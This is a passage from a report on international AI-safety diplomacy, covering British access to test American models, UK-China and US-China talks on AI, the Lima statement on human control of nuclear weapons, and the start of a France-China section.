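Trump then threatened a 100 per cent tariff on countries that taxed digital services, and his administration warned that the threat was "not a bluff". In August Burnham's government signalled that it was willing to reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). The concession may be limited, because Kirkwood cites a Politico report that Britain would replace the tax only once countries had agreed on a global alternative.

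Kirkwood worries that Britain will give up powers to regulate technology in return for a deal of doubtful benefit. The benefit is especially doubtful for AI testing, because the institutes were already cooperating before the deal. The research programmes and access to American computing power are a stronger reason for Britain to want the deal.

### The White House and British access to models

A more direct threat to AI testing came in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, two days after Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations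 in New York, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration aimed to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is a serious concern when a new model may find flaws in software the government uses. The same concern could also be a reason for British testing, since Britain uses much of the same software and its testers might notice a danger the Americans had missed.

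Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, and said it was working with the US government to widen access for foreign partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

The official's explanation was unrelated to tariffs or the digital services tax, and there is no public evidence that Washington was using the models to put pressure on Britain over trade. But the September request kept a new model from the people who were supposed to test it, so it affected testing far more directly than the December pause, which had suspended a memorandum.

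The administration reportedly soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters saw a softer attitude in Washington towards international work on AI safety, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had just told developers to report security incidents. Neither the administration nor the companies had commented at the time, so the Telegraph's report is the only source for the reversal.

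On the day of the Telegraph report, Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the British government was preparing to press for tougher AI security measures and international regulation. Butcher called the White House's reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight over what came next, since the Trump administration had long resisted binding rules for AI developers.

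Britain's legal position remains weak. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, but note that it cannot compel a company to share a model. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But a company might then release the model elsewhere first, and British law could not oblige the American government to let the model leave the United States.

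## Britain and China: AI safety on visits about trade and energy

British and Chinese leaders have discussed AI on most of their visits to each other since August 2023, but their governments have agreed very little about it in writing. Their main joint texts are a declaration they signed with 26 other countries in 2023 and one paragraph in a January 2025 economic document. British ministers have tended to present AI as a danger that both countries should manage, while Chinese leaders have tended to present it as an industry in which both could make money.

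### Cleverly in Beijing

James Cleverly went to Beijing on 30 August 2023, the first British foreign secretary to do so in five years. The Foreign Office's announcement, *Foreign Secretary visits Beijing to further British interests* (2023), listed his aims as cyber security, international security, human rights and cooperation on problems such as climate change.

Cleverly and his hosts, Vice President Han Zheng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, also agreed that AI offered "huge opportunities" and stressed "the need for global coordination to mitigate risks", according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary’s meetings with China’s Foreign Minister and Vice President, August 2023* (2023). Most of the readout concerned disputes over Hong Kong, Chinese hacking, Taiwan, the Uyghurs and Chinese sanctions on British members of Parliament. AI and climate were the only specific subjects on which Britain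 reported any agreement.

Some MPs called the government's China policy "incoherent". Foreign Secretary James Cleverly answered that diplomacy would not change China overnight, but that Britain had to talk to it about global problems (PoliticsHome, *Foreign Secretary Defends China Diplomacy Despite Criticism From MPs*).

### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak's government was then preparing its AI Safety Summit, which the United States had promised in the Atlantic Declaration to attend. Inviting China was more controversial. News broke in September that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher earlier that year on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally classify China as a "threat". Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge", HuffPost UK reported.

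Cleverly confirmed the invitation about a week after the arrest became public. He argued that Britain could not protect its people from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, according to The Independent. A dangerous model can do harm far from where its developers built it, so rules that only allies follow leave people exposed to models built in other countries.

Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider inviting China to the summit and to work with allies instead. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, and that nobody could expect it to keep to what the summit agreed. Her second point was a good reason not to rely on Chinese promises, but a weaker reason to exclude China from a meeting that was only going to produce a political declaration.

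Two days before Cleverly's confirmation, the state newspaper China Daily blamed "anti-China forces" in London for spoiling the progress made on his visit, in an editorial titled *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). At the time, Sunak's representatives were still working out with China what part it would play in the summit.

China attended only the first day of the two-day summit. On 1 November a Chinese vice minister took part, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together on the risks. On 2 November Sunak met a smaller group of governments and AI companies, without China. That group supported testing new models before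 and after release and involving governments in tests for national security risks. Britain, the United States, the European Union and eight other countries endorsed the plan.

China therefore joined in describing the problem but was not part of the arrangement for testing models. Both camps in Britain gained something from this, since Cleverly had China's signature and those who shared Truss's worries could see that Britain had kept the more sensitive work among allies.

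A Carnegie Endowment (2024) commentary credited Britain with acting as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. It also reported that China's leaders had repeatedly praised the summit and that worry about catastrophic risks had grown among Chinese experts and senior officials. The praise gave British diplomats an accepted starting point for later talks, though it committed Beijing to nothing.

### Reeves's economic dialogue, January 2025

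Chancellor Rachel Reeves, Britain's finance minister, travelled to Beijing in January 2025 with business leaders and financial officials to revive a yearly economic and financial dialogue that had lapsed in 2019. The new Labour government wanted growth, and it valued the visit's results at £600 million, according to the fact sheet in its *2025 UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue* (2025).

Reeves and Vice Premier He Lifeng concluded the talks on 11 January with a joint text of 69 numbered paragraphs, the UK government's *2025 UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue Outcomes Document* (2025). Most of it deals with banking, bonds, insurance and trade. In paragraph 51, the two governments wrote that the fast development of AI brought "new opportunities for socioeconomic development", and they committed to "holding a channel of communication on AI". Both governments also welcomed the work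 of the AI Safety Summits, which Britain had started, and the World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai, to seize the opportunities of AI and address its risks.

The paragraph comes at the end of the part on the world economy, right after a commitment to a centre for development finance. The part on trade comes next, and climate and energy have their own part at the end.

Other items were much more specific. China agreed to let whisky importers leave the production date off labels if the bottles carried lot codes, and the two governments set a mid-year deadline for setting up a customs committee. They named no office, date or subject for the AI channel. The document closes with a statement that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

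Because the text was joint, the differences between the two sides appear in their separate statements. He Lifeng listed AI among the fields in which the two economies could cooperate, according to ABC News' *China and UK restart economic and financial talks after 6-year hiatus*. The British fact sheet highlighted Ukraine, human rights and the need for better ways to "speak candidly" about security.

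The AI channel may not have mattered much to the Treasury. When the House of Lords debated the dialogue three days after it took place, Lord St John of Bletso asked about AI governance. The Treasury minister Spencer Livermore answered him in writing later that month. In *FST letter on AI governance*, Livermore (2025) cited the British AI safety institute, its agreement with the American one, the Bletchley Declaration and the coming summit in Paris, but not the channel that his department had just negotiated with China.

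### Miliband's energy talks, March 2025

Wang Yi came to London in February 2025 for a "strategic dialogue" with David Lammy, then foreign secretary. The Chinese side said the two countries had agreed to cooperate more on energy, technology and AI, according to CGTN's *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025). It also announced that the British energy secretary would visit China, according to the China-Britain Business Council's *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Visits UK for 10th China-UK Strategic Dialogue*.

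Ed Miliband made that visit from 14 to 17 March. The Foreign Office minister Catherine West set out his programme in a parliamentary answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2025). He was to sign a clean energy partnership, hold the eighth UK-China Energy Dialogue, and invite his counterparts to London to hold a climate dialogue and sign a climate memorandum.

AI was not part of the programme as West described it, but she said separately that Foreign Office officials had kept up regular contact with Chinese counterparts on AI safety since Bletchley. This contact was less formal than the work on energy and climate, which had a cabinet minister, a numbered series of meetings and a forthcoming memorandum.

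### The AI dialogue of May 2025

Those officials met formally in Beijing on 20 May 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the two chairs as Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, a Foreign Office director responsible for technology. China also sent officials from its economic planning commission, its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Britain sent officials from its technology and trade departments, the Cabinet Office and its embassy.

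The delegations were better matched than those at the Geneva talks a year earlier, because both included diplomats and officials from the departments that deal with AI at home. However, the delegates ranked at least one level below ministers, so they could explain policy but had little power to change it.

They discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI and their governments' policies. They agreed to keep communicating about global AI governance, to help carry out the Global Digital Compact (a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology), and to help developing countries build their AI abilities. The last two were established Chinese priorities. The Chinese account contains nothing about testing models, reporting incidents or military use, the subjects on which Britain would have had most to gain.

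A second round may not have taken place. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026 with the same chairs, departments and results as the meeting exactly a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that the news service put a new date on the old statement.

### Starmer's visit, January 2026

Keir Starmer was in China from 28 to 31 January 2026, the first visit by a British prime minister in eight years. China agreed to halve its tariff on whisky to 5 per cent and to consider letting British citizens visit without a visa. The drug company AstraZeneca announced plans to invest $15 billion in China by 2030. Officials from both countries signed twelve documents on subjects such as trade, food, culture and law enforcement, according to Caixin Global (2026), but AI was not among the reported subjects.

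AI was prominent in the Chinese leaders' remarks. Xi urged more cooperation in education, finance, AI and low-carbon industries, CGTN (2026) reported. Premier Li Qiang listed AI with finance, clean energy, advanced manufacturing and the digital economy, and in the same remarks asked Britain to treat Chinese companies fairly, according to Macao News. In another account of Li's meeting with Starmer, which CBBC (2026) took from Xinhua, AI was an "emerging industry" alongside energy, manufacturing and shipping. None of these remarks presented AI as a danger.

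Downing Street emphasised a different result, an agreement to stop smugglers from obtaining Chinese-made engines for the small boats that carry migrants across the Channel. Dawn's *UK’s PM Starmer tells Xi he wants ‘sophisticated’ ties with China* (2026) reported that British and Chinese officials would share intelligence on supply routes. So the two governments could share some intelligence when the subject was narrow and neither risked revealing much about itself.

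They also agreed to set up a climate and nature partnership, resume a high-level security dialogue and hold a new round of their regular dialogues within the year, according to *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* (Zhang, 2026). The UK government counts a new Financial Working Group as a key outcome of the visit. The group brings together central bankers and regulators from both countries, who report to Reeves and He. There was no sign of a similar group for AI, and Britain did not obtain a joint text devoted to AI, such as the declaration France and China had issued in May 2024.

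### Cooper's visit, June 2026

Yvette Cooper, who had replaced Lammy as foreign secretary, gave AI more attention than any earlier visitor. She met Wang and Han in Beijing on 2 June, then went to Shenzhen, where Huawei and Tencent are based. Birbeck (2026) reports in *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit* that she told a business audience there that growing cooperation on technology and AI was a main reason for her trip.

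The two governments described Cooper's talks differently. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* lists AI as one of three security subjects, along with shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and the war in Ukraine. In the Chinese government's account (2026), she offered to deepen cooperation in trade, finance, energy, AI and climate change. She probably discussed both the dangers of AI and the business opportunities, and each government reported the part it preferred.

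Cooper also proposed "global standards on AI security and safety involving the UN", Newswav reported. She compared them to the international standards for nuclear security, on which Britain and China had worked together despite their differences. The comparison is imperfect, because inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material but not AI systems. But a UN process suits Beijing, which wants the UN to lead on AI, and it would not require Britain to show China anything in private.

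### Spying and research security

Cooper's delegation carried "burner" phones, cheap handsets for use on one trip, for fear of Chinese espionage, according to AJ Bell's *UK's Cooper in Beijing defends warming relations towards China*. Security experts had recommended the same precaution to Cleverly's officials three years earlier. Jamie MacColl, a cyber security researcher quoted in RUSI's *As Foreign Minister James Cleverly visits China* (2023), said the officials had to assume that their hosts would "hack everything".

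Such fears affect what officials can discuss as well as what they carry. An attacker could use a list of the weaknesses that British and American testers find in unreleased models, so Britain could hardly give one to a government that British security services accuse of routinely spying on the country. The May 2025 dialogue dealt mainly with general policy and UN agreements, which were much safer to discuss.

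British law limits research and investment too. Under the National Security and Investment Act of 2021, buyers must tell the government before they take over certain British companies in seventeen sensitive fields, including AI. In 2022 ministers used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The economic text of January 2025 likewise supports investment in digital technology only where the two countries' investment rules can deal with national security risks.

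China has repeatedly asked Britain to take a narrower view of national security. Its ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, called in May 2025 for more exchanges on AI "without overstretching the concept of national security" and invited Britain to send a senior delegation to that summer's conference in Shanghai, China Daily (2025) reported. Wang asked Cooper in June 2026 to define security boundaries "reasonably", according to MLex (2026). Beijing was seeking technology, customers and recognition as a country that helps to write the rules, and Britain could offer recognition more easily than technology.

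### Under Burnham

Andy Burnham's government promised continuity when it took office in July 2026. Miliband, now foreign secretary, met Wang in Manila on 23 July and offered broader cooperation in areas such as climate change. Wang again asked Britain not to treat trade as a security matter. Xinhua's *Chinese FM urges Britain to avoid imposing security implications* (2026) does not mention AI. Xi and Burnham spoke by phone on 8 September. According to Xinhua's *Xi holds phone talks with British PM* (2026), Xi praised both countries' strength in science and technology, and Burnham mentioned climate change as a shared challenge.

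Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied on 4 November that such claims would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). She too called for new international rules under the UN.

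A month later Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, proposed closer contact with Beijing. She told the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December that China remained a security challenge, but that "we can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting" (Europeans TODAY, *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks*, 2026). She also wanted AI companies to let outsiders test their models before release, because "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026).

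A hotline would fit within Britain's security limits better than joint testing, since an official can report that something has gone wrong without explaining how a model works. The United States and China had agreed on such a channel in September. Metreweli announced no agreement with Beijing and no timetable for one.

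## The United States and China under Biden, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and produced no joint text. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was the only specific limit related to AI that the two countries agreed on during Biden's term.

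### The Woodside summit

American diplomats had approached China about military AI before 2023 and felt they "had gotten burned", as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment put it in Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023). They thought the Chinese side was not engaging seriously. But two weeks before the Woodside summit, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

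Before the Woodside summit, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that the presidents were about to renounce AI in drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. The journalist Bill Bishop made a more accurate forecast. He expected only a working group, which he thought Beijing wanted so that it could "complain about tech controls", according to Semafor.

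The presidents met on 15 November, and Biden announced three results to the press afterwards. The two countries would cooperate against fentanyl, resume high-level military communication, and "get our experts together" on the risks and safety of AI. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) pointed out that AI was the new item. The presidents needed less time for climate because their envoys had finished the Sunnylands statement the day before.

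Biden seems to have pressed the issue of AI harder than Xi did. He named AI, drugs and climate change as problems the two countries had to address jointly, while Xi turned quickly to "grave" economic problems and protectionism, according to the South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, in first meeting in a year*. But Xi also listed AI among the two countries' common interests.

The White House published its account of the meeting as *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023).

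| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI talks | To "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" | To "promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation", with "government talks on AI" as one example |
| Place of AI in the relationship | One sentence, after drugs and military communication | An "emerging" area of common interest, like climate change |
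| Technology controls | The United States will keep taking "necessary actions" to protect its security | American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" |

The Chinese readout does not mention AI risk or AI safety. Its wording allows joint research or complaints about chips, whereas the American wording limits the talks to the dangers of advanced systems. Neither readout gives a date, participants or an agenda. Each government could therefore prepare for a different meeting and believe it was carrying out what the presidents had agreed.

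The White House readout lists the enforcement of export controls among the subjects for separate consultations, which gave part of the dispute over chips another forum. But Beijing objected to the controls themselves, and it had no reason to raise that objection in only one channel.

### What each side wanted from Geneva

Arranging a meeting took five months. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold it, according to Martina and Hunnicutt in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The State Department was already urging China and Russia to match an American declaration that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

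Four days before the talks, American officials told reporters that they wanted to compare views on the technical risks of the most advanced AI systems and planned no deliverables. They ruled out technical collaboration and joint research on advanced AI, and said their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). In the previous eighteen months, the United States had revised its rules several times to restrict China's imports of Nvidia's AI chips.

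US officials also intended to complain about China's use of AI. One said China was deploying it in its civilian, military and security sectors in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), an official compared the meeting to Cold War efforts with the Soviet Union to prevent a nuclear war, but would not say whether a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons was likely.

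The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced a broader agenda. The two sides had agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last phrase could easily cover export controls.

*China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that China's representatives wanted the United States to relax its limits on technology transfer, proposed joint research and development, and sought a stronger role for the UN in setting rules for AI. A stronger UN role would appeal to developing countries and make it harder for the American government or American companies to dominate the rules. Only the UN proposal was open for discussion, because the US government had publicly rejected the other two requests before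 the delegations met.

### The meeting of 14 May 2024

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center chaired the talks for the United States. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls.

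Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

The two governments published separate readouts the next day. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described a "candid and constructive" exchange on how each country managed AI risk. It said the United States had stressed the benefits of AI for developing countries and the need for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems, and had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China). It also said the United States had affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open, but did not present this as a shared conclusion.

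Yang's department issued the Chinese readout on its WeChat account, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated it. China said it wanted AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, and the UN to be the main forum for governing it. According to the English version in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China also stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI. The only conclusions China attributed to both sides were that AI brings opportunities and risks, and that they would keep carrying out what the presidents had agreed. Neither government announced another meeting.

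Four people who were in the room later gave a blunter account of the talks to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. The article does not include a Chinese participant's account.

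### Who faced whom

The official lists show that China also sent officials from the ministries and the regulator that oversee its AI companies, which complicates Singer's account of American technical experts facing Chinese foreign policy specialists. The lists do not show how senior those officials were or how much they spoke, so Singer may still be right about who did the talking.

The choice of chair probably mattered more. Yang's department managed the whole relationship with the United States, and export controls were one of China's main grievances. A diplomat with that job would naturally treat AI as part of the relationship, and would have neglected his job if he had not raised the controls. Chhabra and Center could discuss dangerous models at length but were not allowed to negotiate over chips. Each side therefore had much to say about a subject that the other could not or would not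 discuss.

Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, even though the Americans had planned to discuss military uses of AI. This made the Geneva talks poorly suited to detailed work on nuclear weapons. When China held its AI dialogue with Britain a year later, it chose the head of its arms control department as chair, who would have suited the American agenda better.

The delegations also disagreed about the danger. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Times that Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He said they found talk of losing control of such systems "a bit abstract" and tended to regard any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva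 talks, doubts that China was so indifferent, because its technologists follow American AI closely. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, six months before Geneva, so its government had already accepted in writing that the risks existed, though its officials may not have found them urgent.

A joint text was unlikely. The Americans had not asked for one. A text that reflected the meeting would have had to mention either Chinese misuse of AI or American restrictions on China, and the accused side would have refused it. The delegations could perhaps have agreed on general remarks about risk and opportunity, but both governments had already endorsed such remarks at Bletchley and at the UN, so another version would have added little.

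While the officials met in Geneva, American and Chinese experts with close government ties held a longer-planned and more detailed exchange in Thailand, DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported. China-US Focus expected unofficial talks on military AI to remain the most productive. In earlier rounds, participants had clarified terms, reviewed case studies and simulated conflicts involving AI.

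### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments had more success at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which China co-sponsored. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI abilities, with the United States as a co-sponsor.

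Each government put its name to a resolution that set out the other's preferred approach. The American resolution used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which Washington repeated in its Geneva readout when it spoke of building a global consensus on that basis. China's resolution gave the UN a central role and addressed the countries whose support Beijing was seeking. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which echoed Beijing's complaint about export controls without naming the United States.

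Co-sponsorship committed both sides to very little. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and both texts cover only non-military AI. They did not require either country to test a model, report an accident or sell a chip. But they showed that the two governments could support the same text on AI during the months when their officials failed to produce a joint one in Geneva.

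### Sullivan in Beijing and the missing second round

Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said in June 2024 that American officials still wanted to continue the talks after Geneva. He suggested that the governments could exchange information on how they were aligning advanced AI systems with human values, according to China-US Focus.

Sullivan travelled to China at the end of August for three days of talks with Wang, Xi and General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces. The two governments reviewed several Woodside commitments, including those on AI, drugs and military communication, and also discussed climate change, Taiwan, Ukraine and trade.

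China was more definite than the United States about holding further AI talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) says the two sides agreed to a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024), which covers the same meeting, mentions next steps on AI but no second round. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), Sullivan says only that the two sides discussed "work towards" one.

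No second round of AI talks took place before Biden left office. China had announced the talks in the same sentence as a video call between regional military commanders, which took place in September. The commanders had a named counterpart and a defined task, but the AI talks had no date, and both governments could postpone them without breaking a promise.

Neither government has publicly explained why the round did not happen. The coming American election gave Beijing a reason to wait, since a new president might abandon any agreement. Sullivan, quoted in the Times, thought Xi and Wang were sincere about AI talks but saw them as a long process and felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

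Chips were another obstacle. Sullivan and his hosts had a "vigorous give-and-take" on technology restrictions, and he defended the American policy of strictly controlling a small number of advanced technologies. BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024) reported that American officials were then negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan over further limits on China's ability to make advanced chips. If China had joined the AI talks mainly to get the controls lifted, it had little to gain from a second round.

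### What the Lima statement commits each side to

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima. They issued no joint statement, but both governments reported that the two leaders considered it necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English wording is identical in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

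The readouts differed on the rest. The White House also said that the leaders had affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve AI safety, and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's first readout left out both points and mentioned only international cooperation and AI "for good for all". Later that morning, Beijing time, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included both points in almost the same words as the American readout. China had evidently accepted the language but gave it less prominence than the nuclear sentence.

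The commitment is narrow. Each president affirmed a need, so neither country took on a legal duty, and the readouts do not provide for inspections, reports or further meetings. The sentence on nuclear weapons does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", although both governments placed it in their passage on AI.

The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and does not apply to conventional weapons. An AI system could still analyse radar signals, warn of an attack and recommend a response, as long as a human made the final choice. The statement does not define "human control", so giving an officer two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation might satisfy it.

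The United States, Britain and France had earlier gone further, promising to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That would cover much of the analysis before a launch order as well as the order itself. In 2023 the United States included this promise in a draft declaration on military AI that it invited other countries to endorse. It then removed the passage so that it would not become "a stumbling block", the US official Bonnie Jenkins told Breaking Defense.

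### Why this could be agreed when the rest could not

Neither country had to change its plans. In Lima, Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" about nuclear weapons or AI. A year earlier, Joe Wang, a former American official, had told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator" could probably accept human control of nuclear weapons.

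Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, disagrees that the Lima sentence was easy to negotiate, writing that it took more than a year. Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia, China's partner, had opposed similar language in international bodies, so accepting the sentence would visibly depart from Russia's position. China had also declined that September to endorse a document on military AI at a conference in Seoul. Sullivan negotiated the sentence and has an interest in making it sound difficult, but the refusal in Seoul supports his account.

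The promise about nuclear decisions did not require either side to reveal anything, because it came with no means of checking it. Talks on testing would eventually have touched on how American companies probe their models and how capable Chinese models were.

In Lima, Xi complained about American technology controls and Biden defended them, but neither made their statement on nuclear weapons depend on the outcome of that dispute. On 2 December the US Commerce Department tightened the controls on advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment. China responded the next day by banning exports of several critical minerals to the United States. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement. This was a modest success in keeping the issue separate from trade, though the promise was easy to protect because keeping it required no sacrifice from either side.

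The timing also helped. A one-sentence agreement suited both leaders because Biden had two months left in office and wanted a result to pass on, while Xi wanted a stable relationship during the change of president.

### Whether the dialogue was empty

Most of those who planned or attended the Geneva meeting do not claim that it achieved much. Sullivan himself writes that it "didn't produce any significant results", but he defends it because the two sides met at all and identified areas of risk that needed more work. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published a week after the meeting by RSIS, a Singapore research institute, made a similar case. It described the meeting as a useful precedent and recommended human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later talks.

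The two presidents took up that subject in Lima six months later, and Sullivan called the meeting "a breaking of the seal" that showed the countries could agree on something about AI. The dates suggest that the Lima outcome did not originate in Geneva. Both governments described it as building on their AI dialogue, but diplomats routinely credit earlier meetings.

If the nuclear sentence took more than a year to negotiate, work on it began before or around the time of Woodside, at least six months before Geneva. The November 2023 newspaper report of a coming nuclear pledge fits this timing. When a reporter in Lima asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan replied, "we did not have this agreement at Woodside", so the two sides had probably discussed one there. Neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons.

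The agreement more likely came through Sullivan's private channel with Wang, where the two men negotiated the results of summits, than through the Geneva talks. Geneva may still have helped by showing the Americans that Chinese officials would not engage on runaway AI, which would have made a narrower goal more attractive. No participant has said so publicly.

The criticism that the talks were empty is therefore mostly fair for the Geneva meeting, but less fair for the dialogue as a whole. At Woodside the presidents had made AI one of the subjects on which their advisers had to show progress, which kept it on the agenda in Beijing in August and in Lima in November. But the advisers had no working body like the climate envoys' group, which could continue without the people who had set it up.

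Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance Donald Trump would continue any of this. During the transition he advised Trump's team to continue the AI dialogue, but he told The Times that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review described the result as a two-year halt in official contact on AI safety.

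## France, the European Union and China

France and China published a joint declaration on AI during Xi Jinping's state visit to Paris in May 2024. The European Union has also discussed AI with China, and one of its most senior officials spoke in Beijing of "extreme risks", but the two sides have not published a joint text on AI. When their leaders met in July 2025, they agreed on a statement about climate instead.

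### Xi's visit to Paris

Two trade disputes were under way when Xi met President Emmanuel Macron on 6 May. With French support, the European Commission, the EU's executive, was investigating Chinese subsidies for electric cars. China had been investigating since January whether European producers were selling brandy too cheaply. Most of that brandy was cognac, so France had the most to lose. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen joined the two presidents for part of the talks and pressed Xi on subsidies.

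Xi and Macron issued joint statements on the Middle East, AI, farming, and biodiversity and the oceans. *Highlights of the four joint statements released by China and France* (Zhao, 2024) summarises them. In the biodiversity text, the two countries promised to help bring a UN treaty on the high seas into effect early and to oppose illegal fishing. In the farming text, the most commercial of the four, France supported China's entry into the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, and the two sides agreed to explore fully lifting the ban on beef free of mad cow disease.

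Xi also mentioned AI when discussing business in a statement that day, listing it with green energy, smart manufacturing and bio-medicine as "emerging areas" for cooperation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). He offered an "upward balance" in trade, which suggests he wanted France to sell more to China rather than China to sell less to France.

### The AI declaration point by point

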